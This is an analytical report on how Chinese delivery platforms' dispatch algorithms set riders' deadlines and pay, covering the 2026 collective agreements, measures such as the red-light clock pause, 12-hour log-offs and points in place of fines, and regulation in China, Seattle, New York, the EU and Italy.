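There are also doubts within China. In *当平台算法学会“商量”，奔跑者才更有尊严*, 王郁彪 (2026) welcomes the agreements but warns that signing a rule is different from applying it. He adds that the talks have yet to settle the harder problems of working hours, injury insurance and social security. China has more than 84 million workers in these new forms of employment, so the agreements cover about 30% of them at most. Many of the rest work for smaller platforms or subcontractors.

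China Labour Bulletin's criticism is older but more damaging, because it concerns what happened after an earlier agreement. In 2019 a delivery riders' union in Bengbu, Anhui province, signed what officials called China's first collective agreement for the industry, less than a month after the union was founded. Local officials later reported that all the Ele.me and Meituan riders in the city, more than 1,900 people, had joined. In May 2021 Li Zhuoran, an Ele.me rider there, died on a hike organised by his delivery station. The station had signed him up as self-employed, and his family had to go through arbitration and a court case to prove that he was an employee. When China Labour Bulletin called the city's union federation in December 2022, the federation had not heard of the case or helped the family.

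The 2026 national agreements could succeed despite the failure in Bengbu, because they have ministry support and include some promises that workers can check for themselves. But Bengbu shows that the number of workers covered is poor evidence of protection. Better evidence would be how many appeals riders win, how much platforms deduct from their pay and what happens to injured riders.

### How compliance will be checked

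The guidelines cover publishing the results of negotiations, carrying them out and evaluating them regularly. Local unions are supposed to monitor compliance and start a second round of talks at platforms' branches and at the partner firms that manage many riders. The second round matters because a partner firm could undermine a national promise, for example by replacing a late fine with a smaller attendance bonus.

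On 2 December 2026, the federation set up a 49-person committee to support the work. According to Workers' Daily's *网约车司机、外卖骑手受聘专家委员会* (2026), 12 members are drivers, riders and couriers with years of experience on the platforms, and the rest include lawyers, academics and union officials. Separate groups for the four industries will study algorithms, help prepare negotiations and assess the results. The worker members are also expected to gather complaints and monitor whether platforms keep their promises.

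Workers' Daily also called for the results of negotiations to be signed and published promptly, so publication was apparently unfinished. Riders can't hold a platform to an agreement they haven't read. Even with the full text, the 12 worker members could check only what riders can see, such as deductions and late replies to appeals. The committee would need records from the platforms to find out whether the dispatch software follows the published rules. It would also need accident figures to judge whether those rules are safe, and none of the commitments on Wang's list requires a platform to provide those figures.

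## What platforms changed and what the changes did

Chinese platforms had been revising their rules for almost six years before they signed the 2026 agreements. They gave riders more time, replaced fines with points, limited loads and hours, and paused the delivery timer at red lights. Most of these changes relieved one kind of pressure on riders and left others in place.

### The eight minutes of 2020

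Meituan and Ele.me responded within two days of *Renwu*'s investigation. According to the South China Morning Post's *Meituan, Ele.me relax food delivery time targets after backlash over risky conditions*, Meituan said its dispatch system would give riders eight extra minutes to wait for lifts and slow down at junctions, and would add more time or stop taking orders in bad weather. Ele.me said it would let customers offer to wait up to 10 minutes longer.

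Ele.me kept its delivery deadlines and gave riders extra time only if the customer offered it. Many people were willing to wait that week, and more than 29,000 liked a comment from a user whose friends didn't mind waiting 10 more minutes. But Chen Liteng, an e-commerce analyst, expected customers' demands to stay the same in the longer run. Riders also can't plan a route around extra time they may not get.

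The eight extra minutes Meituan allowed riders were a substantial concession. Jin Zhuangzhuang, a station manager, remembered a 38-minute limit for 3 km deliveries in 2018. If that limit still applied, riders would have had 46 minutes, about what they had in 2017.

Whether such a concession lasts depends on whether the platform adds it once or to every new prediction. In the earlier example of the shrinking deadline, hurried riders had pushed the deadline down to 20 minutes, while a careful rider needed 26. If the platform raises the deadline to 28 once and keeps retraining as before, the deadline returns to 20 after seven rounds. If it adds eight minutes to every new prediction, the deadline can never fall below 28. Meituan's wording suggests the second approach, but its announcement promised a change without reporting measured results.

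### From fines to points

Meituan changed its penalty for lateness in stages. In 2022 it began replacing fines with a star rating for specialized riders, who work from local stations. The points system had reached 80 cities by December 2024, according to TechNode. That month Meituan started a trial with crowdsourced riders in Quanzhou, who lost points for late orders and gained them for punctual ones. The trial scheme became the "safe and punctual card" (安准卡) in early 2025, modelled on China's driving-licence penalty points, 赵 reports. The trial covered 22 cities by August 2025, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* (2025), and the card has since spread nationwide.

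A Meituan rider whose score falls too low after repeated late deliveries must take training or stop receiving orders for a while. Alibaba's Taobao Flash Sale, formerly Ele.me, uses points mainly to decide who gets a bonus. Its crowdsourced riders start with 70 points, gain some for smooth deliveries and lose at most 2 for a late one, according to Yicai. Riders with more than 75 points earn extra.

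A flat fine makes every late order cost the same, but under Taobao Flash Sale's rules the cost depends on the rider's points. A rider with 90 points can be late and keep his bonus, while a rider with 76 may drop to 74 and lose it. If the bonus were worth 100 yuan, that late order could cost him 40 times the 2.50-yuan fine in the earlier examples, at least until he earned the points back. Reliable riders can relax, but those near the threshold may have more reason to hurry than before.

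Riders disagree about the result. *Food delivery platforms to do away with financial penalties, sparking debate* (Guo and Wang, 2025) quotes a Meituan rider who expected to rush less. Another rider, Zhao Xuena, worried that a low score would reduce her wages, because she has to complete a certain number of orders a day and the system doesn't give priority to riders with low scores. Riders can win points back through training, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation, but they lose working time if the training is long.

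Chinese commentators who welcomed the end of fines noticed the same link. Qin Xin'an (2026), in *为平台取消超时罚款叫好*, is reassured that deliveries won't slow down, since points still tie punctuality to order priority and rewards. Xu Saiya (2026), in *取消超时扣款折射治理温度*, warns that riders will remain under invisible pressure if platforms don't make clear how they deduct points and when a low score affects orders. The points system also doesn't change the piece rate, so a fast rider still earns more during the lunch rush.

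### Where the pilot results come from

Late orders reportedly rose by only about 0.8% in some pilot cities after fines ended, while complaints fell by 12%. Both figures come from *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), a compilation by the Ningbo news service Yongpai of reports from CCTV News, Beijing Business Today and two local outlets. The article introduces the figures only with the words "data show", without naming the platform, the cities, the period or the source of the data.

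Even the size of the change is unclear, because the 0.8% rise could be relative or in percentage points. If 5% of orders were late before, a relative rise would bring the share to 5.04%, a negligible difference, while a rise in percentage points would bring it to 5.8%, or 16% more late orders.

Yongpai attributes the fall in complaints to riders becoming less anxious and paying more attention to service. Customers may also have had less to complain about because of how the apps displayed delivery times. By May 2026 the three main delivery platforms were showing customers a time window instead of an exact minute, according to Workers' Daily's *“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？* (2026) and an accompanying report. Without dates for the pilot, the two explanations cannot be separated. Meituan says user experience and riders' interests were "stable" overall in its own trials, but gives no numbers.

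Neither figure measures safety. One rider told Yongpai that he no longer panics at a red light. Another, who was usually on time, said the end of fines made little difference to him and that he would rather have five to ten more minutes.

### Fewer orders at once

Li Xincang, who leads a team of more than 110 Meituan riders in Beijing, says he used to carry up to 12 orders at a time and now gets six or seven, with more reasonable deadlines. This is one experienced rider's account, from a profile of Li in *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026), not a figure for the platform. Four months later, Li told another newspaper that he usually took 8 to 10 orders at the lunch peak, though he may have meant the whole rush rather than a single load.

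Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD, the third large delivery platform, have all capped the number of orders a rider can have at once, and riders can choose a lower limit for themselves. A tired or inexperienced rider can therefore take fewer orders at a time without refusing all work. But a smaller load can mean less pay. Suppose a trip with 12 orders takes 80 minutes and a trip with six takes 45. The rider delivers nine orders an hour with the larger load and eight with the smaller one, so at the same fee per order his hourly pay falls by about 11%. Riders who need the money will probably set their limit as high as the platform allows.

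Platforms still have good reason to bundle orders. Taobao Flash Sale reports a "combined-order rate" of 90%. *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers* (Li, 2025) explains that combining orders means pairing a long delivery with short ones nearby. Good pairings reduce riding, as the earlier examples showed, so a high rate is compatible with safer work. Whether the work is safer depends on how much of the saved time the rider keeps.

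### Logging riders off after 12 hours

In December 2024 Meituan began limiting riders' working time. The app reminds riders to rest after eight hours in a day and logs them off after 12. The app counts only the time they have an order, so a rider who waits two hours for work could be out for 14 hours before reaching the limit. Taobao Flash Sale logs riders off for 20 minutes after 11 hours of continuous deliveries, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026).

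Few riders reach Meituan's limit. The company says the average rider delivers for five to six hours a day and that it logs off 0.54% of riders on a given day. But it logged off one rider, Wan Denghui, more than 200 times in just over a year. He told Workers' Daily that he had been overworking because of money problems and that he now feels less tired.

The 12-hour limit mostly affects riders when they could earn the most. The share of riders it logs off is 57% lower in the slow season than in the busy season. Xu Pengfei, who manages a Meituan station in Beijing, said riders ask him to lift the restriction when orders surge or the weather is bad. A rider who makes 30 yuan an hour and wants to work 14 hours loses 60 yuan a day. If he needs that money, he has to earn it within the 12 hours, which gives him a new reason to ride fast.

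When Meituan's limit takes top earners offline, other riders pick up their orders. *外卖骑手收入与工作强度如何平衡* (2024), a newspaper report on the early pilot, quotes riders in Nanjing who found orders easier to get once the top earners had gone offline. But the limit covers only time on Meituan, so a rider could work a thirteenth hour on Taobao Flash Sale or JD. Meituan's figures can't show how many riders do this, and a crash in that hour would look like another platform's problem. To close this gap, platforms would have to share records of riders' hours.

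The dispatch system may encourage the long hours that another of the platform's rules cuts off. Zhou Yunchuan, who leads a team of riders in Chongqing, said that those who work hardest get higher priority and better orders, so many start early and stay late to protect their position.

Hours are also a rough proxy for fatigue. A rider who stops at 11 hours and 50 minutes every day works about 83 hours a week without the app ever logging him off. Yuan Zhe, an economist at Zhejiang University, suggests weekly or monthly limits, and more weight for continuous riding, peak hours and bad weather. He also proposes checking whether riders' lateness and complaints rise during the day, which would help show where the limit should be. Platforms already have the data for this.

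### How the red-light pause works

In January 2022 a Meituan rider in Beijing suggested on the company's forum that the app add a minute to the delivery time for every traffic light. By April Meituan was testing a time allowance in Shenzhen based on riders' average waits on each stretch of road. In 2025 it began predicting the lights on each route and assigning orders to riders who had enough time to stop at those lights, as Ma Jiangbo's *等红灯不再扣时间，系统开始替骑手“停表”* (2026) recounts. An allowance based on averages still gives too little time to a rider who meets every light on red. On 31 July 2026 Meituan and the Suzhou police began pausing the delivery clock for the actual wait at about 1,100 junctions.

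The process has six steps:

1. The traffic lights send their current state to the police's signal control system.
2. The police pass it to Meituan through a secure connection. In Wuxi, the first city with full coverage, the delay is under a second.
3. Meituan's software combines it with the rider's position, direction and route to work out which light he is waiting for.
4. The app shows him a countdown and tells him that it is recording the wait.
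5. The software adds the wait to every order he is carrying.
6. When he completes an order, the app extends that order's deadline by the total wait and shows him the result.

The third step is hard because GPS positions drift between tall buildings, so a rider at the kerb can appear to have crossed already, and because bicycle lanes often have their own signals.

Because of the fifth step, riders receive more minutes in extensions than they spend waiting at red lights. Suppose a rider with three meals waits 60 seconds before the first delivery, another 45 before the second and another 30 before the third. The extensions are 60, 105 and 135 seconds, or five minutes in all, for 2 minutes and 15 seconds of waiting. This is fair, since each wait delays every meal still in the box, but it makes the average extension per order longer than the average wait per order.

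### What riders gained from it

In Beijing, the pause covered 4.24 million orders between 13 August and 5 November, about 50,000 a day, and gave riders an average of 45 extra seconds on each, according to Meituan's figures in Xinhua's *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (2026). Meituan also says riders benefited 760,000 times. If that figure counts each rider once a day, riders who benefited gained an average of about four minutes a day across five or six orders.

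The national totals conflict. IT之家's *美团“红灯停表”单均补时63秒登上热搜，已覆盖1847万笔订单* (2026) gives 25.86 million orders by 12 November, with an average of 63 seconds added per order, but it also cites a 2 December Meituan post that gives a running total of 18.47 million and an average of 62 seconds. A running total can't shrink, so either the two counts cover different things or one is wrong.

Forty-five seconds can still matter to a rider. Li Xincang told Beijing Daily's *“红灯停表”让守规矩的骑手不再“吃亏”* (2026) that he had gained seven or eight minutes by early afternoon, enough to walk into housing estates and up stairs instead of running. He said other riders miss out because the red-light pause works only with Meituan's own navigation open. Many experienced riders don't use the navigation because they know their area well, so they may never learn that the pause exists. Others prefer a different map app and don't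 want to keep switching. Meituan says it needs the navigation data to confirm that a rider is waiting for a light. A rider in Chaoyang district told Xinhua that the clock keeps running at some junctions because the pause works only where Meituan has the signal data.

It is also unclear from Meituan's public explanations how much of the 45 seconds is new. Meituan's delivery times already included an average allowance for red lights. If the live extension comes on top of that allowance, riders gained the full 45 seconds. If it replaces the allowance, riders who waited longer than average at red lights gained time, but the average rider may have gained very little.

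A Meituan manager told Economic Daily that the pause at red lights extends the time used to assess riders but does not change the estimate shown to customers (*骑手不需再为等灯延时买单*, 2026). A rider whom Meituan counts as on time can therefore still be late by the customer's estimate, and the customer can still phone him or leave a bad review. Meituan says it may start showing customers when a rider is waiting at a light.

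Meituan says some riders in Suzhou took more orders after the pause began. Caijing's *美团“等灯停表”试点征求骑手建议* (2026) reports that a rider at a meeting in Beijing asked whether the added time would count towards his 12-hour limit, because he wanted to keep earning. If he used to run red lights and now stops, he will reach the limit after fewer deliveries.

### The evidence on crashes

The Suzhou police compared almost a month of the pause with an equally long period before it. Besides the 27.5% fall in red-light offences, they recorded 12.4% fewer crashes involving riders in the urban area, according to CCTV News's *缓解骑手“时间焦虑” 外卖“红灯停表”试点满月成效显著* (2026). The whole city had more than 6,800 such crashes in the first half of the year, or about 1,130 a month. A 12.4% fall from that level would be about 140 crashes, while chance alone would typically make two months differ by about 45. The urban area has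 fewer crashes than the whole city, so chance could explain more of the fall there, but probably not all of it.

It is harder to rule out other changes as causes of the improvement. Meituan spent 70 million yuan in 2025 on rewards for riders who stop at red lights, about 55 yuan per award, and planned to continue in more than 200 cities in 2026. In Beijing, riders who break traffic rules too often must attend training in person or lose access to orders the following week. Li Xincang says a session takes one to two hours with travel, which would cost a rider 30 to 60 yuan in lost work. If Suzhou tightened similar rules that summer, these incentives could account for part of the improvement. The publicity around the launch could also have contributed.

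The pilot results suggest that the pause wasn't the only cause. In the two pilot areas, red-light running fell by 20.9% in the first 20 days, less than the 27.5% fall reported for the whole urban area by 25 August. The periods and measures differ slightly, and Taobao Flash Sale introduced its own pause in another urban district on 17 August. But if the pause had caused most of the fall, the fall should have been largest where the pause started.

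The police could test this with records they already have. Suzhou, Beijing and Wuxi introduced the pause on different dates, and Suzhou and Beijing began with only some districts. A difference-in-differences study could compare riders' crashes at connected junctions with those at similar junctions not yet connected, and continue beyond the first month.

The other changes have less evidence behind them. Li's article reports that riders' violations and accidents in Shanghai fell after Ele.me revised its algorithm in 2025, but gives no figures. Ele.me had also introduced service points and a voice-controlled helmet, and one rider said the app had stopped sending him against traffic. Any of these could have contributed to the fall. The evidence for the eight minutes, the points, the order limits and the log-off comes from company statements and from riders quoted in the press, who mostly talk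 about lateness, hours and stress. The academic study from South Korea measured accidents directly, but it evaluated automatic dispatch, a different change.

### A slower assumed speed and longer deadlines

A national standard issued in December 2025 recommends that platforms calculate delivery times with an average e-bike speed of no more than 15 km/h. In August 2026 Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD agreed to do so in Beijing. At that speed a 3 km ride takes 12 minutes. A rider who travels at 20 km/h covers the distance in nine minutes, which leaves three for red lights and other stops.

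A cap like this also stops fast riding from shortening later deadlines, as explained earlier, although rushed handovers can still shorten them. Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026) describes the cap as applying to the estimate shown to customers. If so, it will spare riders some angry calls, but it will reduce their penalties only if the platforms also apply it to riders' deadlines.

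Taobao Flash Sale favours longer deadlines overall. A manager there told Xinhua that platforms should set a minimum time for every order, account for stairs and lifts as well as red lights, and provide an appeals channel for unusual problems such as road closures. The company also runs the pause in parts of Suzhou and in Qingdao. Xinhua gives no figures for how much time the company's riders have gained or how their riding has changed.

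### Patching one delay at a time or leaving slack

CCTV's reporter followed a rider in Wuxi who reached a customer's door with three minutes left and had to call repeatedly before anyone answered. The red-light pause had given him 1 minute and 29 seconds, but he got no extra time for the unanswered calls. Other riders described delays at restaurants and the gates of housing estates. When a platform allows extra time for only one kind of delay, riders still have to make up the others, often on the road.

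Suppose an order can run into five delays: a red light, a slow kitchen, a locked gate, a full lift and a wrong address. Each happens on one trip in five, independently of the others, and adds three minutes. The platform can allow three more minutes each time a delay occurs, or give every order three minutes of slack.

| | Trips on which the rider must make up time | Average extra time per order |
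|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 67% | 0 minutes |
| Patch for red lights only | 59% | 0.6 minutes |
| Three minutes of slack | 26% | 3 minutes |
| Patches for all five delays | 0% | 3 minutes |

Patching every source of delay works better than adding the same average time to all trips as slack, because the extra minutes go to the trips that need them. Patching only one does little. To patch them all, the platform must know about every delay and be able to measure it. Meituan took four years to go from an average allowance for red lights to a live one. Likewise, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, nobody can protect an attribute that isn't on the list. Slack also covers delays that nobody thought of.

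But slack is easier to lose, because the dispatch software may fill it with another order and customers who see a longer estimate may choose a faster rival. China's internet regulator complained in May 2026 that some platforms wouldn't change until others did. Meituan has said it will explore giving riders at least 15 minutes beyond a reasonable estimate in some situations. That would be 20 times the average red-light extension in Beijing, so Meituan would have far more reason to worry about competitors.

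A grace period avoids part of this problem. A JD rider in Beijing told Beijing Daily that his platform doesn't penalize him for orders up to seven minutes late, and that it also pauses the clock at red lights. The customer sees the same estimate as before, so JD doesn't look slower than its rivals. And if the dispatch software still measures lateness from the original deadline, the extra seven minutes shouldn't lead it to assign the rider another order.

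## What regulators and courts have required

Rules that apply to every platform can end the prisoner's dilemma that keeps deadlines tight, if regulators enforce them. China's rules have gone furthest on delivery times. Seattle and New York have focused on pay, and the European Union has focused on workers' right to know how automated decisions affect them and to challenge those decisions.

### The "strictest algorithm" and the middle value

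In July 2021, ten months after *Renwu*'s investigation, China's market regulator and six other national bodies issued joint guidance on delivery riders. Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* reproduces it in Chinese and English. Under the guidance, platforms should not use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders, and they should loosen delivery deadlines. They should also set reasonable order numbers and on-time rates through methods such as 算法取中, roughly "taking the middle value".

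The guidance doesn't define the middle, and translators disagree about the term. Pekingnology translates it as "algorithm selection" and explains it as people stepping in to stop the strictest version. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) translates it as "moderate algorithm".

One natural reading is that deadlines should follow typical trips instead of the fastest ones. Suppose seven riders deliver similar orders in 18, 20, 21, 23, 27, 30 and 36 minutes. The four fastest each saved six minutes by breaking traffic rules. The table shows three ways to set a deadline from these trips.

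| The deadline is | Minutes | Late if riders repeat these trips | Late if everyone rides lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| the fastest trip | 18 | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| the median trip | 23 | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| the second-slowest trip | 30 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Using the median trip instead of the fastest gives riders five more minutes. But if the four riders who broke the rules had obeyed them, the seven trips would have taken 24, 26, 27, 27, 29, 30 and 36 minutes, with a median of 27. The recorded median of 23 minutes is therefore four minutes too short, and none of the seven riders could meet it lawfully. The slow-end rule avoids this bias here only because the slowest riders happened to obey the law.

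In October 2026 the labour ministry published draft rules on this problem. Article 28 would stop companies from using data from rule-breaking, or "significantly abnormal" data, in general assessments, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？* (2026). Without the four rule-breaking trips, the median in the example is 30 minutes, which is longer than the lawful median of 27 because the rule-breakers also had slightly easier trips.

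To apply Article 28, a platform has to detect the violations. Location records show riding against traffic fairly well, but the platform can easily miss a red-light offence where it has no signal data. The ban on abnormal data could also hurt riders. If the platform missed the four violations and discarded the 36-minute trip as abnormal, the median would fall from 23 minutes to 22. The ministry could prevent this by specifying that delays from a slow kitchen or a broken lift count as normal.

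### Rules on recommendation algorithms

A month after the 2021 guidance, China's internet regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, and the final rules took effect in March 2022. They mostly concern news feeds and social media, but one provision covers software that dispatches workers. That provision, which Sheehan and Du describe as vague, requires platforms to protect workers' rights, including adequate pay and rest, but sets no limit on delivery times.

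The rules forced Meituan and Ele.me to describe their algorithms in a public registry. In its entry, Ele.me emphasises that it will not adopt the "minimum delivery time" and shows how riders can ask for more time in difficult conditions. Meituan describes using the longest of four estimates. An employee at one of the two companies confirmed to Sheehan and Du that adjusting the delivery algorithms became a top engineering priority in this period. This is one anonymous account, and the registry entries don't show how much time riders gained. Still, the account suggests that even vague rules can redirect engineers when the government is clearly paying attention.

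Investors expected the 2021 guidance to be expensive. Meituan lost about $60 billion in market value over two days, more than 100 times the antitrust fine it received that year. The fall is a poor estimate of what slower deliveries would cost, because the guidance also covered minimum pay and social insurance, and the government was cracking down on large technology companies at the time.

### A minimum of 30 minutes

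A fixed minimum delivery time avoids the problem of biased trip records. Shanghai's main platforms now give riders at least 30 minutes for short deliveries when they assess punctuality, according to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026). The figure comes from a norm that a local e-commerce association published. Meituan has said it will also test 30-minute limits.

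Fast trips can't push the deadline below the 30-minute minimum, no matter how many riders run red lights. The minimum helps riders most on very short trips. One Meituan rider told *Renwu* that he once had 20 minutes to wait for an order, collect it and take it one kilometre, and that he rode so fast he bounced out of his seat. A 30-minute minimum would have given him ten more minutes.

The minimum time limit does much less for longer trips. The Ele.me rider in Beijing who complained in 2019 about his shrinking limit for 2 km still had 30 minutes, and Jin Zhuangzhuang remembered having 38 minutes for 3 km in 2018. Both limits are above the minimum. To protect riders on those trips, a regulator would need a minimum that rises with distance, such as one based on the 15 km/h riding speed in the national standard.

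### Which Chinese rules are binding

In April 2026 the Communist Party's central leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidance on platform work. Xinhua's *China strengthens protection of rights, interests in new occupations* (2026) reports that it calls for stronger governance of platform algorithms and pay that reflects workers' tasks and the intensity of their work. The guidance also has purposes beyond riders' safety. According to Sinocism's translation (2026), its goals for 2027 include more standardised employment practices and Party organisations that reach all of these workers.

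The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers* attributes political weight to the document, arguing that officials can neglect a ministry's guidelines but not a mandate from this level. MLex's *China targets platform algorithms, unfair commissions to boost gig worker protections* (2026) calls the document policy guidance, and a rider probably couldn't win a case based on it alone.

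Seven departments prepared the October draft, which has 54 articles, and the public could comment on it until 8 November. It would require companies to set reasonable deadlines, workloads and limits on simultaneous orders, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *外卖员、主播等权益新规* (2026). Ban Xiaohui, a law professor at Wuhan University, expects the rules to carry more force than the earlier guidance once they are in effect.

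| Measure | What it does about delivery times | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance of July 2021 | Rejects the "strictest algorithm" and asks for looser deadlines | No |
| Recommendation-algorithm rules of 2022 | Require dispatch software to respect workers' rights, with no time limits | Yes |
| National standard of December 2025 | Recommends a riding speed of at most 15 km/h in estimates | No |
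| Central guidance of April 2026 | Asks for stronger governance of algorithms | No, but politically weighty |
| Shanghai's 30-minute minimum | Sets a floor for short deliveries | No, it is a trade association's norm |
| Labour ministry draft of October 2026 | Requires reasonable deadlines and excludes rule-breaking data | Not until the ministry issues it |

The only binding measure in the table is one of the least specific. The draft would improve on it, but the word "reasonable" is open to many interpretations. Scholars have asked for more detail on matters such as road closures, the distance a rider must actually travel, and when a rider may refuse an order without a penalty.

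National legislation could settle more, but it is unlikely soon. Li Gan and Dong Baohua (2026), in *构建和谐劳动关系的再反思*, note that the legislature's 2023 plan listed labour standards for platform work among the topics needing further study. They also doubt that mandatory labour rules are the best answer, and would rather give workers better alternatives by enforcing competition law and strengthening support that doesn't depend on any one company. This could help a rider who is free to leave a bad platform. It would help less if every platform sets tight deadlines to compete with the others, in which case a common minimum standard would address the problem more directly.

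### What counts as an hour of work

Rules on hours and pay depend heavily on whether waiting counts as work. The 2021 guidance asked platforms to warn riders after four hours of continuous deliveries and then send them no orders for 20 minutes. A separate labour ministry guideline, *新就业形态劳动者休息和劳动报酬权益保障指引*, leaves companies and workers' representatives to negotiate maximum hours. Under that guideline, the app should stop sending orders when a worker reaches the limit.

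This guideline defines working time as the time a worker spends on orders, plus an allowance for waiting, preparation and physical needs. The two sides negotiate the size of the allowance. The driver in the earlier example is online for ten hours, spends six of them on trips and pickups, and earns 180 yuan where the minimum is 22 yuan an hour. If the allowance is 20%, he has worked 7.2 hours and earns 25 yuan an hour, which is legal. A 50% allowance would raise his working time to nine hours and reduce his pay to 20 yuan an hour, which is below the legal minimum.

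The October draft would also account for what workers spend on their own equipment, according to Xinhua's *新就业形态劳动者权益保障新规回应哪些关切* (2026). If the driver's car costs him 40 yuan a day, he is left with 140 yuan. Even with the smaller allowance, that is only 19.4 yuan an hour, so the platform would have to pay him more.

Another clause in the draft would make the company pay damages if a worker injures somebody while carrying out a task, but the company could recover the money from a worker who acted deliberately or with gross negligence. This would give platforms a new financial reason to prevent crashes that hurt pedestrians. But if courts treated running a red light as gross negligence, the platform could recover much of the cost from the rider, even though its deadline gave him a reason to run the light.

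### Seattle and New York

Seattle and New York both set minimum pay for people who deliver restaurant meals, but only New York makes the apps pay for waiting.

Seattle's law took effect in January 2024 with an initial minimum of 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, and at least $5 per order. The minimum for an order that took 20 minutes and covered four miles was therefore $11.76. Workers earned nothing for the time between orders.

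*Delivering Higher Pay?* (Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak, 2025) used trip records from several apps to study the results. Pay per order rose, although lower tips cancelled part of the increase. People who had already been delivering a lot completed fewer orders and spent more time waiting. The drop in orders offset the higher pay per order, so their monthly earnings didn't change.

The economists explain this by noting that anyone can join. Suppose a worker completes three orders an hour at $8 each and earns $24. If the law raises the fee to $12, more people sign up, and once he is down to two orders an hour, he earns $24 again. Newcomers now share the money, so unchanged hourly earnings don't show that delivery workers as a group gained nothing. Earning the same from fewer orders might also reduce workers' risk on the road, but they drove further between orders.

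At New York's hourly minimum of $22.13, a worker who spends 20 minutes on each order and waits 10 minutes for the next costs the app about $11.07 in wages per order. If he waits 20 minutes, each order costs $14.75. An app with too many idle workers therefore loses money, so apps in New York restricted who could log on and when.

Hourly earnings in New York City rose sharply after the apps began paying the minimum, and the number of deliveries did not collapse the way opponents had warned it would. But the earnings average covers only people who got work, so it leaves out anyone who couldn't log on. Uber Eats and DoorDash also began asking for tips after checkout instead of during it, and tips fell. The city later required apps to ask for the tip when the customer pays.

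When too many delivery workers compete for orders, those in Seattle spend more time waiting without pay, and those in New York lose access to the app. New York's ride-hailing drivers were locked out for a similar reason.

Paying by the hour also shifts the benefit of speed from the worker to the company, which saves five minutes' pay when a worker finishes five minutes sooner. The company then has a reason to push for speed, and it can do so by removing slow workers. This may be why some New York workers still rush even though their pay no longer depends on it.

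### Explanations and human decisions in Europe

The EU's Platform Work Directive focuses on workers' legal status and their rights against automated decisions. National governments adopted it in October 2024 with no votes against and only Germany abstaining (Philipp Dunkel, *Zero for 27*, Thoughts of European blog, 2026). If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law will presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

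Several rights apply to self-employed workers too:

- Platforms must disclose the main factors in their automated decisions and how much each one matters.
- They may not collect data while someone isn't working, or process data about a worker's emotional state.
- A person, not software, must decide to suspend or close an account.
- Workers can demand an explanation and a review of important decisions, and the platform has two weeks to reply.
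- Platforms must evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years and involve workers' representatives.

The directive's safety article comes closest to regulating dispatch itself. Platforms must assess whether their automated systems create a risk of accidents, stress or physical strain, and take preventive measures. They may not use these systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. A union could argue that a deadline requiring 35 km/h on an e-bike breaks this rule. But the article covers only people with an employment relationship, so its reach depends largely on the presumption of employment. A self-employed rider can demand an explanation of the deadline but can't use this article to have it changed.

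Most Europeans don't have these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the laws. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, and France was still drafting its law. By 3 December the count was four, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists with the other three.

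The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a rider in Paris generally can't rely on it in a lawsuit against a private company until France passes its law. The European Commission can take late countries to court, and they risk fines, but that takes time. Stawiska reports that unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws when they implement the directive.

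### The Italian cases

Italian authorities acted against delivery algorithms years before the deadline, using laws they already had.

Deliveroo used to rank its riders in Italy by reliability and by how often they worked at busy times. Higher-ranked riders could book shifts first. A rider who cancelled a shift late or failed to appear lost ranking, even if the reason was illness or a strike. Three unions sued, and on 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the ranking was discriminatory and ordered Deliveroo to pay €50,000 in damages.

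Treating every absence alike was enough for the court to find that Deliveroo had discriminated, because some riders had legally protected reasons to be absent. The court didn't need to find that anyone at Deliveroo had wanted to punish strikers. The on-time rate has a similar defect when a platform counts kitchen delays against the rider, though a slow kitchen isn't a protected ground under discrimination law.

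Platforms often cite trade secrets as a reason not to disclose how their software works. Deliveroo did not show the court exactly how the ranking worked, and this counted against it. Once workers have shown that a rule probably discriminates, a company that keeps the details secret may be unable to defend itself.

Italy's data protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo in the country. In 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million, partly because Foodinho had not explained how it scored riders or given them a proper way to contest automated decisions. In 2024 it fined the company €5 million, following an investigation opened after a young rider died in a crash in Florence and the company sent an automated message closing his account. The authority found that the app had passed riders' locations to other companies, even when the riders weren't working. It also ordered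 changes, including a ban on using riders' facial data to verify their identity.

These cases dealt with rankings, data and deactivation. They show that a court or regulator can make a platform change its software without a new law for algorithms, but neither case set a delivery time or measured whether riders became safer.

### Appeals in China and international standards

China's October draft contains some similar rights. A person would have to check the facts before a company stopped sending a worker orders, closed an account or demanded a large payment, except in emergencies affecting public safety or the public interest. Workers who objected to a decision about pay, hours, assessments or a closed account would get an answer from a person within 48 hours.

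The difference between these two protections matters for small fines. 财经杂志's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026) describes a rider in Henan who arrived at a shop that was open but not taking delivery orders. He cancelled the order, and the platform fined him 50 yuan. It rejected his appeal because his evidence didn't show the shop's details. Fifty yuan probably isn't a large payment, so the software could still fine him automatically. But a person would have to answer his objection within two days, and the company would have to correct the fine if the objection was valid.

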